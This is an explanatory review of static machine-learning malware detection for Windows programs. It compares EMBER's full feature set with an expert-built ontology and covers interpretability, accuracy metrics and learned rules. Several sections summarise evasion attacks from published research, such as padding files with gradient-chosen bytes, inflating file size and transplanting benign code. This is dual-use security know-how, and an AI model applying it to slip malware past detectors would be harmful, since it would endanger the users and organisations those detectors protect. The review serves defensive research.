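# Expert-chosen and full feature sets in machine-learning malware detection: interpretability, accuracy and robustness to evasion

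## What a malware classifier measures in a file, and what an attacker can change

Malware detection means deciding whether a program is harmful, preferably before anyone runs it. For a long time, antivirus products did this mainly by matching files against patterns from known malware, which works poorly on new variants. With machine learning, a developer instead collects many files already labeled malicious or benign, measures each one, and trains a classifier to find combinations of measurements that separate the two groups. The trained classifier then scores new files. Researchers have built such detectors for Windows programs since at least 2001. Many use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis, which runs the file in a closed test environment and records what happens, takes more time and equipment than static analysis.

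Each measured property is a feature. Commonly used extractors compute more than two thousand features per file, whether or not a person could make sense of them. Some researchers prefer a much smaller set that malware analysts find meaningful, and they drop features such as file size, linker version and byte histograms. They argue that the dropped features explain nothing and that an attacker can easily change them. Whether each argument holds depends on what the features measure, how a detector uses them, and what an attacker can do to a file without breaking it.

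### The parts of a Windows program

Windows programs and libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file starts with headers, which tell Windows how to load the program, followed by sections, which are blocks of content that Windows maps into memory. The first header is left over from DOS, the operating system that preceded Windows. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2020) note in *Adversarial EXEmples* that a modern system needs only two parts of it, the letters MZ at the start of the file and a four-byte pointer to the real header. The real header gives the processor type and a timestamp. The "optional header" comes next and, despite its name, is required in every program. It holds the version of the linker (the tool that put the finished file together), the size of the code, the address where execution begins, and pointers to further tables, the data directories.

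Sections hold the program's code, its data, and resources such as icons and fonts. The code section is named .text by convention, but Windows accepts any name. Each section also has flags, and Microsoft's documentation defines separate ones for running the section as code, reading it, writing to it and sharing it in memory.

The import table lists the functions that the program uses from libraries, most often from Windows itself. These functions suggest what the program might do, though a program can import a function and never call it. Strings are runs of readable text anywhere in the file, such as web addresses. A digital signature, if the file has one, links it to a publisher's certificate.

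Windows needs some of these fields to run the program, while others only record how it was built. Microsoft defines the linker version field as the version of the linker that built the file. The timestamp should show when the file was compiled, but nothing forces it to be accurate, as Raff and Kapoor (2026) stress in *Trouble With Time*.

### One malicious file in EMBER's terms

Much of this literature shares one extractor and dataset, EMBER. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released measurements from 1.1 million PE files and the code that computes them. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it, and benign only if none had, which they say makes the dataset relatively easy to classify. For each file, the extractor writes a record with eight groups of features. *Semantic Data Representation for Explainable Windows Malware Detection Models* (Švec,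 Balogh and colleagues, 2024) prints a shortened record of one malicious file, which first appeared in January 2018 and belongs to the Fareit malware family.

| Feature group | What it holds | Values for the Fareit file |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Size on disk and in memory, numbers of imported and exported functions, presence of a signature, resources and so on | 2,261,028 bytes on disk, 1,912,832 in memory; 17 imported functions; no signature |
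| Header | Timestamp, processor type, linker and other version numbers | Timestamp 708992537; 32-bit Intel; linker 2.25 |
| Sections | Name, size, entropy and flags of each section, and which one execution starts in | Starts in CODE: 443,392 bytes, readable and executable, entropy 6.53 |
| Imports | Names of imported functions, by library | DeleteCriticalSection, TlsSetValue, Sleep and others from kernel32.dll |
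| Exports | Names of functions offered to other programs | None |
| Byte histogram | Count of each of the 256 possible byte values | 96,506 bytes of value 0, 8,328 of value 1, 5,582 of value 2, and so on |
| Byte-entropy histogram | How often ranges of byte values occur in stretches of low or high entropy | 256 counts, starting 0, 4,229, 269, 247 |
| Strings | Number and average length of readable strings; counts of file paths, web addresses, registry keys and the letters MZ | 7,762 strings; 9 web addresses; no paths or registry keys; MZ 11 times |

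Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are, from 0 for a single repeated value to 8 for data that looks random. Compressed and encrypted content scores close to 8. Much malware is "packed" in this way and unpacks itself in memory. To build the byte-entropy histogram, the extractor slides a 2,048-byte window across the file and sorts the bytes in each window into a grid of 16 entropy levels by 16 ranges of byte values.

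An analyst can use some of these entries. Nine web addresses in an unsigned program are worth a look. The file also has a section for thread-local storage, an ordinary Windows mechanism that some malware abuses to check for a debugger before the main program starts. Other entries are much harder to use, such as the fact that zero bytes make up about 4.3% of the file. Anderson and Roth count occurrences of the letters MZ because every PE file starts with them, so a second occurrence may point to another program hidden inside. They call this weak evidence, and a file of this size filled with random bytes would indeed contain the pair about 35 times by chance.

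The timestamp is harder to interpret. It counts seconds from the start of 1970 and decodes to 19 June 1992, more than 25 years before anyone reported the file. The date looks forged, and malware authors do forge timestamps, but wrong timestamps are also common in harmless software. Some build tools overwrite the field on purpose so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Raff and Kapoor examined EMBER2024, a successor dataset, and called a timestamp obviously bad if it was zero, before 1995, in 2030 or later, more than a day after the file's first appearance, or repeated at least 1,000 times in the collection. By that rule, 24% of the benign training files and 45% of the malicious ones had a bad timestamp. A classifier can use this difference, but it is much less useful to an analyst examining a single file.

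### From names to numbered columns

A classifier takes a fixed number of numeric inputs, but a record contains lists of names of any length. EMBER converts these lists into a fixed number of columns by hashing the names. For each import, the code joins the library and function names into one string, such as kernel32.dll:Sleep, and a hash function turns this string into an arbitrary-looking but repeatable number. That number selects one of 1,024 columns, which records that some name with this hash was present. EMBER hashes library names into another 256 columns and exported functions into 128. For sections, the name selects the column and the section's size or entropy is the value.

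Hashing can put unrelated names in the same column, and nobody can recover a name from the column number. When Raff and Kapoor asked which features separated malicious from benign files in a model of bad timestamps, three of the top fifteen were "import function hash bins", numbers 1225, 976 and 670, and they could not trace any of them to a single function. Imported function names are among the more informative parts of the record for a human reader, but the standard full feature set loses them before they reach the classifier, so a column that nobody can interpret may well come from a property that a person could have understood.

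Version 1 of the EMBER feature set has 2,351 columns. Version 2 has 2,381 columns in nine groups, which *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) lists by name; the ninth covers the data directories. According to *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025), imports take up 1,280 of those columns and the byte histogram 256, so more than half of the EMBER features are hashed import names. The feature version is separate from the year of the files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) explains that the 2017 files exist with either version and the 2018 files with version 2.

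Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, introduced version 3 along with a new dataset of 3.2 million files. It has 2,568 columns. The additions include:

- every field of the DOS header
- the Rich header, an undocumented record of the tools that took part in the build
- details of the signature, such as whether the certificate is self-signed and how far the signing date lies from the compile timestamp
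- 88 columns for errors and warnings that arise when software parses a malformed file
- searches for 76 kinds of string, where earlier versions had four

Joyce and colleagues also count the data directories as new, although version 2 already had a group of that name. Some of the added features are easier to interpret than others. An analyst can explain a self-signed certificate to a colleague, but most of the DOS header consists of fields that Windows no longer uses.

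### Two inputs that both go by the name "raw"

Anderson and Roth use "raw features" to mean the extractor's whole output before hashing. Nobody has removed any features from that output, but people still chose what to measure, such as linker versions and web addresses, and wrote the code to find it. The term "full feature set" is clearer because it doesn't suggest that nobody chose the features.

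A raw-byte model needs no extractor. The best-known is MalConv, a neural network that Edward Raff and colleagues introduced in 2017. As Demetrio and colleagues describe it, the network represents each of the 256 byte values, plus a padding symbol, as a point in an eight-dimensional space, and learns the positions of these points in training. 128 filters then scan the file in windows of 500 bytes. For each filter, the network keeps only the strongest response and discards its location in the file. A final layer turns the 128 responses into a score. The version trained on EMBER's files reads only the first megabyte of a file, so it would process less than half of the Fareit file.

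Attack studies often target MalConv, a network that learned its own features from bytes. A successful attack shows a weakness in that network, but it does not show whether removing the byte histogram makes a feature-based detector safer. Testing that requires a separate experiment.

### Scoring a detector

A classifier labels a file malicious if its score exceeds a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that score above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of malicious files that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. Researchers commonly fix the false-positive rate at 1% or 0.1% and report the resulting detection rate. At 1%, an organisation that scans a million benign files gets 10,000 false alarms.

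The other common measure is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every possible threshold. AUC equals the chance that a random malicious file scores above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It therefore reflects performance at many thresholds that nobody would use.

Suppose there are 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious files. Detector A gives its highest scores to ten of the benign files, followed by all the malicious files and then the other 990 benign files. A random malicious file outscores a random benign one 99% of the time, so the AUC is 0.99. But if only one false positive in 1,000 is allowed, the threshold has to sit above every malicious file, and detector A catches none of them. Detector B ranks 900 malicious files first, then all the benign files, then the remaining 100 malicious files.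 Its AUC is only 0.90, but it catches 900 malicious files with no false positives.

Real detectors are less extreme, but the effect is visible in the original EMBER results. Anderson and Roth trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and reached an AUC of 0.99911. This model detected 98.2% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1% and 92.99% at 0.1%. At the stricter setting it therefore missed about one malicious file in 14, even though its AUC was within a thousandth of perfect. MalConv, which they trained on the same files, had an AUC of 0.99821, only 0.0009 lower, but at the 1% setting it missed half as many files again, 2.7% against 1.8%. Recent work such as *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports detection at both false-positive rates alongside the AUC.

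Unlike these figures, robustness involves an attacker. It is the share of the malware detected before an attack that the detector still catches afterwards, for a stated set of attacks. Files that the detector missed from the start do not count, since an attacker has no need to disguise them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) followed this rule in a study of Android malware, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. Of 5,952 malicious apps, an ordinary detector caught 5,330 and a hardened variant caught 4,108, and the researchers attacked only the apps that each detector had caught. Under this rule, a detector that catches only one malicious file in a thousand is perfectly robust if it still catches those files after the attack, so robustness figures should be reported with the detection rate.

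### What limits an attacker

An evasion attack changes a malicious file so that a detector classifies it as benign, but the file still does what the attacker intended. In similar, better-known attacks on image classifiers, the attacker changes many pixels by tiny amounts so that the classifier's output changes but a person sees the same picture. The change has to be small because people will look at the image. Defences for image classifiers therefore assume an upper limit on the size of the change, usually written ε, and try to guarantee that no change below this limit alters the output.

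Malware has no such limit. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the victim never looks at a program's bytes, so a large change takes the attacker hardly more effort than a small one. If an attacker added another 2,261,028 bytes to the Fareit file, none of them zero and none of them ever used, its size would double and its share of zero bytes would fall from 4.3% to 2.1%. The code, its flags and the 17 imports would stay the same, and the program would do the same harm.

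An attacker must still keep the program working, and some edits need more access than others. Adding material is mostly easy, and off-the-shelf tools can add sections automatically. Removing an import generally takes the source code, which somebody who bought the malware ready-made may not have. Clearing the execute flag on the CODE section would stop the program on any system that enforces the flag. Gimenez and colleagues think an attacker can alter almost any static feature at least partly, just by bloating the file, so sorting features into changeable and unchangeable is too simple. The direction of a change matters more than whether the feature can be changed at all. A feature is fragile if an attacker can easily push it in the direction that lowers the malware score, which depends on the detector as well as the file.

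Pierazzi and colleagues conclude from attacks on two Android malware detectors that counting altered features overestimates how robust a defence is. One of the detectors, Sec-SVM, is hardened by spreading its weight evenly over many features, so that an attacker has to alter more of them. The attack transplanted pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones, and it did have to add more features against Sec-SVM. But every modified app evaded the detector it targeted, excluding apps on which the transplanting software crashed, and most modifications took less than 100 seconds. The reasoning does not depend on the platform.

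They also supply the standard vocabulary. The problem space is the set of real objects, here working files, and the feature space is the set of vectors that a classifier takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns a file *z* into its vector *x* = φ(*z*). In feature space, an attack is a search for a change δ such that the classifier labels *x* + δ benign. Turning the changed vector back into a file is difficult because φ has no inverse. Many files can share one vector, and many vectors correspond to no file. For example, if the number of imported functions in the Fareit vector is set to zero but the import columns stay filled, a classifier will still return a score, although no program has those features. An attacker also cannot lower the share of zero bytes alone, because the shares of the 256 byte values must add up to one. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening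 Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) names the general types of constraint: features that the attacker cannot alter, data types, and fixed relations between features. The problem barely arises with images, because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

An attack on real files therefore applies a sequence of transformations *T* and has to live with the outcome, which Pierazzi and colleagues write as

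φ(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + δ + η.

The last term represents side effects, which are feature changes made only to keep the file valid. Adding a function call, for example, also adds its parameters and dependencies. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker can rarely compute them in advance. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on files can succeed only if some permitted change in feature space would succeed. The converse holds only if the attacker can also produce a working file for every permitted vector. An experiment that only edits vectors can therefore rule out attacks if its constraints are right, but an attack it finds may not correspond to a working file.

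Gimenez and colleagues turn all this into a definition. Let *M* be the set of transformations open to the attacker, and write *P* ≤ *P′* if those transformations can turn program *P* into program *P′*. A classifier *f* with threshold τ is robust against *M* if, whenever *P* ≤ *P′*,

*f*(φ(*P*)) ≥ τ implies *f*(φ(*P′*)) ≥ τ.

In words, no available edit turns a detected file into an undetected one. This definition depends on *M*, the set of available edits, and not on the size of the edit, so a detector may be robust against added sections but vulnerable to an attacker who can rewrite the imports. Because the formula contains both *f* and φ, a designer can try to improve robustness by changing either the classifier or the choice of features it uses.

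## Which features experts leave out, and the reasons they publish

The clearest published case of choosing features for their meaning is the PE Malware Ontology, which Švec and colleagues built from EMBER's records. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. This one mainly describes files, sections and actions. Švec and colleagues wanted software to use this vocabulary to learn rules that a security analyst could read directly, such as a rule about files with two high-entropy sections and odd section names. They therefore included only features that "make sense from an expert's point of view".

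### What the ontology keeps

The ontology has 195 classes, most of them actions that a program might perform. Its main parts are:

| Part | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| File features | 15 | Yes-or-no properties, such as a digital signature, thread-local storage, web addresses, several executable sections, or more than one occurrence of the letters MZ |
| Counts | 7 | Imports, exports, debugging symbols, occurrences of MZ, file paths, registry keys, web addresses |
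| Section flags | 4 | Whether the section may be executed, read, written or shared |
| Section features | 3 | High entropy, a non-standard name, permission both to write and to execute |
| Actions | 139 | What the imported functions would let the program do, in 17 categories such as networking and file handling |

The ontology also stores each section's name and exact entropy. Eight of the file features and all three section features only restate information already in the ontology. Švec and colleagues include them because experts already treat them as signs of malware, and because some learning software cannot express a condition like "at least two sections with the execute flag".

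The actions replace the long lists of imported functions. Švec and colleagues took most of them from Malware Attribute Enumeration and Characterization (MAEC), a community standard for describing malware, and wrote a table that assigns Windows functions to actions. For example, EnumProcesses, Process32First and Process32Next all become "enumerate processes". They left out functions with no matching action. MAEC has separate actions for different types of web request, but the ontology has only one, because an import list shows that a program can send a request but not which type. They also added actions for encrypting, decrypting and generating keys. The actions are much easier to read than EMBER's hashed columns, although an action still means only that the program imports a suitable function.

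In these terms, the Fareit file is an executable with 17 imports, no exports and nine web addresses. It has relocation data, resources, thread-local storage and a non-standard number of MZs. Švec and colleagues print part of its description, and that part lists five actions: creating a window, sleeping, reading a registry value, and releasing and deleting a critical section (a lock that stops two threads from using the same data at once). Harmless programs do all of these things too, so an analyst can understand the description and still not know whether the file is malicious.

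Another problem with the MZ feature is that it partly measures file size, which Švec and colleagues deliberately left out. The pair of letters also turns up by chance, so a few hundred kilobytes of compressed pictures will nearly always add an extra occurrence.

### Thresholds borrowed from an analyst's tool

Two of the yes-or-no features are thresholds on numbers. A section has high entropy if its entropy is above 7.0, and a file has few imports if it imports fewer than 10 functions. Both should suggest packing. *I-MAD* (2019), a paper on an interpretable malware detector, explains that a program with abnormally few imports probably looks up its functions while running or keeps most of its import list in encrypted data.

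Švec and colleagues took both thresholds from the default settings of pestudio, a tool that security teams use for a first look at a suspicious file, and checked them against the whole of EMBER. The data supported the entropy threshold, with many more sections above 7.0 in malicious files than in benign ones. The import threshold did not clearly separate the two groups, because large numbers of both malicious and benign files import fewer than 10 functions, and no other cut-off worked clearly either. Švec and colleagues concluded that the import count is not a strong indicator by itself, but they kept it, with pestudio's threshold, in case it helped in combination with other features.

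Švec and colleagues leave out the byte histogram, although they acknowledge that features like it significantly improve accuracy. So they chose features by expert opinion rather than predictive value, and for that opinion they cite two handbooks, *Practical Malware Analysis* (2012) and *Mastering Malware Analysis* (2022). They leave to future work user studies in which security experts would judge the rules learned from the ontology.

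### Why the dropped features predict, and why they explain little

Švec and colleagues name file sizes, linker versions and byte histograms as examples of features they left out. Their ontology also omits timestamps. Their reasons are that such features "would hardly provide meaningful, easily interpretable explanations" of why a file is malware, and that rather trivial attacks could defeat a classifier that used them.

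An earlier version of the paper, *Knowledge-Based Dataset for Training PE Malware Detection Models* (Švec, Balogh and colleagues, 2023), stated the first reason more strongly, calling the same features "meaningless for distinguishing between malware and benign samples". That goes too far, and the group no longer says it. A short companion paper, *Towards Explainable Malware Detection with Structured Machine Learning* (Švec, Bisták and colleagues), accepts that some of the dropped features are statistically useful and objects only that they are hard to interpret and open to attack. This position is more defensible, because a feature can separate two groups of files without showing why a particular file belongs to one of them.

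File size, for example, can help a classifier because collections of malware and of ordinary software contain different kinds of program. *A Static Malware Detection System Using Data Mining Methods* (2013) reports that a related header field, the size of the initialized data, is usually much larger in benign files. Analysts also use file size, which Hexacorn's malware analysis blog post *Good file… (What is it good for) Part 1* lists among the basic properties that can together mark a file as probably harmless. But a size of 2,261,028 bytes is no reason to suspect a file, since any kind of program can be that size.

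File size does occasionally help analysts explain a malicious file. An analyst writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes short reports on current threats, examined a malicious program that arrived in an archive of only 442 kB. Almost 99% of the unpacked file was zero bytes. The analyst assumed that the attacker had inflated it to get past scanners, which commonly skip files above a maximum size.

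The linker version helps detect malware because it indicates which tools built a file, and malware authors don't use the same mix of tools as other programmers. *A Static Malware Detection System Using Data Mining Methods* ranks header fields by information gain, which measures how much a field reduces uncertainty about whether a file is malicious. The major linker version is among the top 20 and differs significantly between malicious and benign files.

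The Fareit file shows how indirect this evidence is. Its linker version, 2.25, and its 1992 timestamp both appear to be defaults of Delphi, a programming tool that Borland originally sold. The evidence for the timestamp is good. Hexacorn's *The not so boring land of Borland executables, part 1* (2014) gives the same number, 708992537, and attributes it to a bug in Delphi 4 through Delphi 2006 that put this compile time into many files. The compiler therefore most likely wrote the date, even though it looks forged.

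The evidence for the linker version is weaker. An anonymous page, Packet Pursuit's *delphi vcl certificate harvesting*, lists 2.25 as the expected value for a Delphi build. Mertens (2026), in *Some Malicious PE Stats*, scanned 690,689 PE files from a public malware collection and found linker version 2.25 in 36,673 of them. But a search for telltale strings attributed only 26,346 files in the collection to Delphi or Borland's C++ compiler. Either the search missed at least 10,000 such files, or other tools also write 2.25.

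A classifier that relies on either value in the Fareit record has therefore learned something like "probably built with an old version of Delphi". That may well be useful. *Increased Use of a Delphi Packer to Evade Malware Classification* (Muhammad, Ahmed and Vaish, 2018) describes attackers who wrap malware in a packer made with Delphi. A file packed this way would normally carry the packer's header values, whatever malware was inside. But harmless Delphi programs have the same values, and neither value indicates what a program does.

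An analyst who recognises the default date can still learn from it. Hexacorn treats the false date as forensic evidence of the compiler, and adds that a Delphi file's resource directory may hold a more believable date. In one example, the header gives June 1992 and the resources give December 2010. So how much an analyst can learn from a header field depends partly on what they know about compilers.

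A byte histogram reflects what a file mostly consists of. Text, machine code, padding and compressed data each have a typical mix of byte values, and a classifier can detect these differences without parsing the file's structure. The histogram ignores the order of the bytes, so shuffling them would destroy a program but leave its histogram unchanged. Few of the 256 numbers mean much on their own.

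The histogram as a whole is sometimes readable. The analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center used one to demonstrate that the inflated file was nearly all zeros. And the section entropy that Švec and colleagues keep is itself a summary of a byte histogram. If *pᵢ* is the share of a section's bytes that have value *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where values that never occur count as zero. A section that used 128 of the 256 possible values equally often would score exactly 7.0, the threshold for high entropy. Švec and colleagues thus replaced 256 numbers for the whole file with one number for each section, and they chose a number that analysts already know how to interpret.

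### The one citation behind the robustness reason

The claim about trivial attacks has little published support behind it. The 2023 version of the ontology paper gives no source for it. The later version cites one study, and the companion paper cites the same one: Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*. They attacked MalConv, the network that reads a file's bytes directly, and trained or obtained three versions of it:

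- a small model, trained on 8,598 files to resemble earlier studies
- a ready-made model, which EMBER's developers had trained on EMBER's files
- a large model, trained on 12.5 million files, of which 2.2 million were malicious

The second model's results are labeled EMBER, which is easy to misread. The model's input was the raw bytes of the files in that dataset, not EMBER's extracted features.

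For each experiment, Suciu and colleagues picked 400 malicious files that the model detected and that were smaller than 990,000 bytes. (The Fareit file would have been too large.) They added up to 10,000 bytes after the end of each file, where the program never uses them, and counted how many files then passed as benign. They tried random bytes, bytes copied from the start of benign files, and bytes chosen with the help of the model's gradients, which indicate how the score responds to small changes in the input. Random bytes never worked, on any model and at any length. The other two gave these success rates:

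| Bytes added | Copied, small model | Copied, EMBER files | Copied, large model | Gradient-chosen, small model | Gradient-chosen, EMBER files | Gradient-chosen, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1% | 0% | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 6% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 33% | 71% |

MalConv's design explains much of this. Each filter keeps only its strongest response, so added bytes affect the output only if they activate some filter more strongly than anything in the original program does. Random bytes apparently don't do this, but bytes chosen using gradients can, and they then displace the program's own features.

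Suciu and colleagues also changed bytes in the unused gaps between sections. After these changes, 15% of files evaded the model trained on EMBER's files, with an average of 291 bytes changed, and 28% evaded the large model, with an average of 1,117. These changes do not alter file size, so this evasion cannot have depended on size.

The study supports the general worry that an attacker who knows a learned detector's internals can sometimes get malware past it by changing bytes that the program never uses. Its support for the claim about dropped features is much weaker. In their introduction, Švec and colleagues give file size as their example of a feature that invites attack, but the study they cite found no weakness there. Suciu and colleagues included the random bytes partly to test whether an attacker could exploit anything the model had learned from file length. Every such attack failed,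 so they concluded that the model had not learned input size as a feature.

The failure of random bytes also doesn't show that size or byte histograms are safe to use. MalConv had neither as an input, and the attack added only 10,000 bytes. In a file of 990,000 bytes with the Fareit file's share of zeros, adding that many random bytes would lower the share from 4.27% to 4.23%. An attacker could add far more. None of the attacks changed the linker version, so the experiments don't show whether that field is safe to use.

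The word "trivial" also fits the study badly. The simplest attack failed completely, and copying from benign files got at most 2% of malware past either of the two models trained on realistic amounts of data. The attacks that worked needed access to the model, and of the files they produced that evaded one of these two models, at most 2 in 400 also evaded the other.

A simpler argument for dropping linker versions needs no attack study. Windows does not use the field to run a program, so an attacker can write any number there, and Mertens warns readers never to trust such header data for this reason. But the same argument applies to parts of the ontology. Windows accepts any section name, so "non-standard name" is about as easy to change as the linker version. An attacker who can add imports can also take a file above the threshold of 10. If ease of change were the test, these features should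 have been dropped too. The ontology instead keeps the features that analysts have names for.

### How common the exclusion is

All three papers that give this rationale come from one group of researchers at two universities in Bratislava, so they are weak evidence that experts often drop these features. Projects that keep these features or similar ones are easy to find, including some that put interpretability first. In the most direct counterexample, *I-MAD*, the detector takes numerical header fields as inputs because they could form different patterns in malware and benign software. Švec and colleagues concede that such patterns may exist but drop the fields.

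Other researchers have collected header fields in bulk:

- *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2017) uses 115 header features, 112 of them numerical, for its main baseline. The paper calls this the "domain knowledge approach", so here the expert's contribution was to extract the fields.
- *Multi-feature Dataset for Windows PE Malware Classification* (2022) describes 18,551 malicious files by their libraries, imported functions, 52 header fields and 100 values taken from sections.

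Some practitioners look for malware in these low-level details. Yonts (2012), in *Attributes of Malicious Files*, compared more than 2.5 million malicious files with a control group to find anomalies that could serve as warning signs. The security company Arctic Wolf documents similar signs for its customers in *Threat indicators*. "Anachronism" means that the date recorded for when a file was written appears to be false, which the company calls atypical of professionally written software. "AppendedData" means that the file has extra content beyond its normal areas. Both turn a low-level property into a statement that a person can understand, much as the ontology does with entropy. They can still mislead. The rule for "Anachronism" will flag a good deal of harmless software unless it makes an exception for Delphi's 1992 date.

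Researchers also use reduced feature sets for other reasons. Gimenez and colleagues, for example, use 40 features in their work on robustness. This evidence doesn't show how many unpublished or less prominent projects drop file size, linker version and byte histograms, so it is safer to say that projects sometimes drop them than that they often do. By contrast, Anderson and Roth included the linker version in EMBER, the field's main benchmark, from the start, and EMBER2024 added more header fields.

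## What analysts gain from features they can read

Švec and colleagues tried out their ontology in a case study of concept learning, which searches logical descriptions built from a fixed vocabulary for one that fits the malicious files and excludes the benign ones. The ontology supplied the vocabulary, so every description consists of terms such as "high-entropy section" or "enumerate processes".

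### How concept learning finds a rule

Call the ontology *O*, the malicious training files *E*⁺ and the benign ones *E*⁻. An ideal description *C* would satisfy

*O* ⊨ *C*(*e*) for every *e* in *E*⁺ and for no *e* in *E*⁻,

where *O* ⊨ *C*(*e*) means that file *e* provably fits the description. Such a description may not exist, or may take too long to find, so in practice the software settles for an approximation.

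The search usually starts from the most general description, "anything", which fits every file. A refinement operator turns this into more specific descriptions, such as "an executable file", and then refines those further, as in "an executable file with a high-entropy section". For each description, the software counts how many malicious and benign training files fit. It then uses a heuristic to select which description to refine next.

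Švec and colleagues compared four algorithms:

- OCEL looks for a single description of all the malware.
- CELOE does the same but favours short descriptions.
- PARCEL collects many partial descriptions, each fitting some of the malicious files and few or none of the benign ones, and joins them with "or".
- SPARCEL also learns descriptions of benign files, which it uses as exceptions.

PARCEL produced this rule, here in slightly shortened notation, where ⊓ means "and":

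≥2 has_section.(HighEntropy ⊓ NonstandardSectionName)

The rule means that the file has at least two high-entropy sections with unusual names. This is common in packed malware, which keeps its encrypted code in custom sections. Another PARCEL rule describes a file that starts executing in a section without the execute flag and imports a function for changing memory permissions. The program may use that function to make the section executable once it is running. With either rule, an analyst knows which parts of the file to check.

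CELOE's even shorter rule matches any executable in which the letters MZ occur more than once. The Fareit file fits the rule, but so would many large files, because the pair also occurs by chance. The rule is easy to understand, but it can lead an analyst to wrongly suspect an embedded program.

### What the learned rules catch

Švec and colleagues used samples of 1,000 files, half of them malicious. They tuned the algorithms on one sample and tested eight configurations on five others, using five-fold cross-validation (splitting a sample into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been the test set). The table gives averages for six of the configurations. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) and the detection rate.

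| Algorithm and setting | Malware detected | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARCEL, richer rule language | 73% | 27% | 0.72 |
| PARCEL, richer rule language, some errors allowed | 72% | 28% | 0.72 |
| OCEL | 74% | 35% | 0.70 |
| CELOE | 77% | 40% | 0.70 |
| SPARCEL, simpler rule language | 33% | 4% | 0.48 |
| PARCEL, simpler rule language, no errors allowed | 29% | 3% | 0.43 |

The other two configurations detected about half of the malware, with false-positive rates of 12%.

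An F1 of 0.72 is only slightly better than the 0.67 obtained by flagging every file in a sample that is half malicious. Accuracy is a fairer measure here, and the best configurations classified 72% of files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Benign files are also much more common in practice than in these samples. *Experimental Evaluation of Description Logic Concept Learning Algorithms for Static Malware Detection* (Švec, Balogh and Homola, 2021) cites a large case study that found about 80 benign files for every malicious one. At that ratio, the best SPARCEL configuration would raise about 30 false alarms for each malicious file it caught. The most cautious PARCEL configuration would raise about eight, but it would miss 71% of the malware. Švec and colleagues still consider cautious rules useful, because a rule that precisely describes a small part of the malware may point to a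 particular type, and several such rules could be combined.

Even within this vocabulary, the more accurate rules were harder to read. PARCEL and SPARCEL had the best F1 scores, but they joined so many partial descriptions that the complete rule was long and hard to follow. OCEL and CELOE each gave one concise description but raised more false alarms. Each part of a PARCEL rule is easy to read, so an analyst who sees only the part that a file matched may not mind the length of the whole. Length matters more to someone who wants to know what the detector will do in general.

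Some of the weakness comes from the method rather than the vocabulary. Each PARCEL or SPARCEL training run on a sample of 1,000 files took about two hours on 12 processor threads, and Švec and colleagues consider training on all of EMBER infeasible on ordinary hardware. They attribute the low accuracy partly to small samples and partly to missing features, such as byte histograms, but the case study has no run that separates the two causes.

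The 2021 experiment used a much smaller ontology of 15 classes. One of its rules flags a file that has a thread-local storage section, or at least three suspicious behaviours other than loading functions at run time. The Fareit file has such a section, so the rule would flag it. The highest accuracy in that experiment was 82.4%, but 80% of the files in the test set were benign, so flagging nothing would have scored 80%. On a balanced test set, the same rule was 66.2% accurate.

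A later paper, *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis* (Homola, Anthony and colleagues, 2025), describes training OCEL separately on five malware families and joining the resulting rules with "or". The F1 score rose to 0.91, with a false-positive rate of only 0.24%. Members of one family share many properties, so the search has less to cover. The result is impressive for readable rules, but it applies to five known families, and there is no reason to expect a rule for one family to match another.

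### Decision trees and logic-based networks

Faster methods can use the same kind of vocabulary on far more data. Homola and colleagues converted the ontology into yes-or-no columns for all 800,000 labelled EMBER files. A decision tree using 200 of these columns reached an accuracy of 91.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf can be written as a rule. Roughly, one rule labels a file as malware if it is not a library, has no section named pdata and no writable section named didat, but has a readable section named coderpub. The terms are clear, but to an analyst who doesn't know what coderpub is, the rule explains about as little as a linker version does.

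Anthony, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks*, used neural networks that take yes-or-no inputs and learn to rely on a small number of them. To explain one verdict, the network lists the relevant inputs, joined by "and". To explain malware in general, it joins the most useful of these local rules with "or". An unnamed cybersecurity expert commented on four local rules:

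- A high-entropy section, no debugging information, and the file is not a library. The expert took this as a sign of packed malware.
- A section that is both writable and executable, and no debugging information. Malware can use such a section to inject code into itself.
- A high-entropy section and no digital signature. This again points to packing.
- A high-entropy section, and a .text section that is both writable and executable. This points to packed or encrypted code.

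The expert found all four meaningful. Anthony and colleagues add that the rules were more general than those from concept learning.

The networks were much more accurate than concept learning. In a comparison on 5,000 files, they reached 87% accuracy, against 72% for the best concept learner. Trained on 600,000 files and tested on 200,000, they did better still, depending on the number of inputs:

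| Inputs | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| 50 | 91.3% | 9.5% |
| 200 | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| All | 87.0% | 11.8% |

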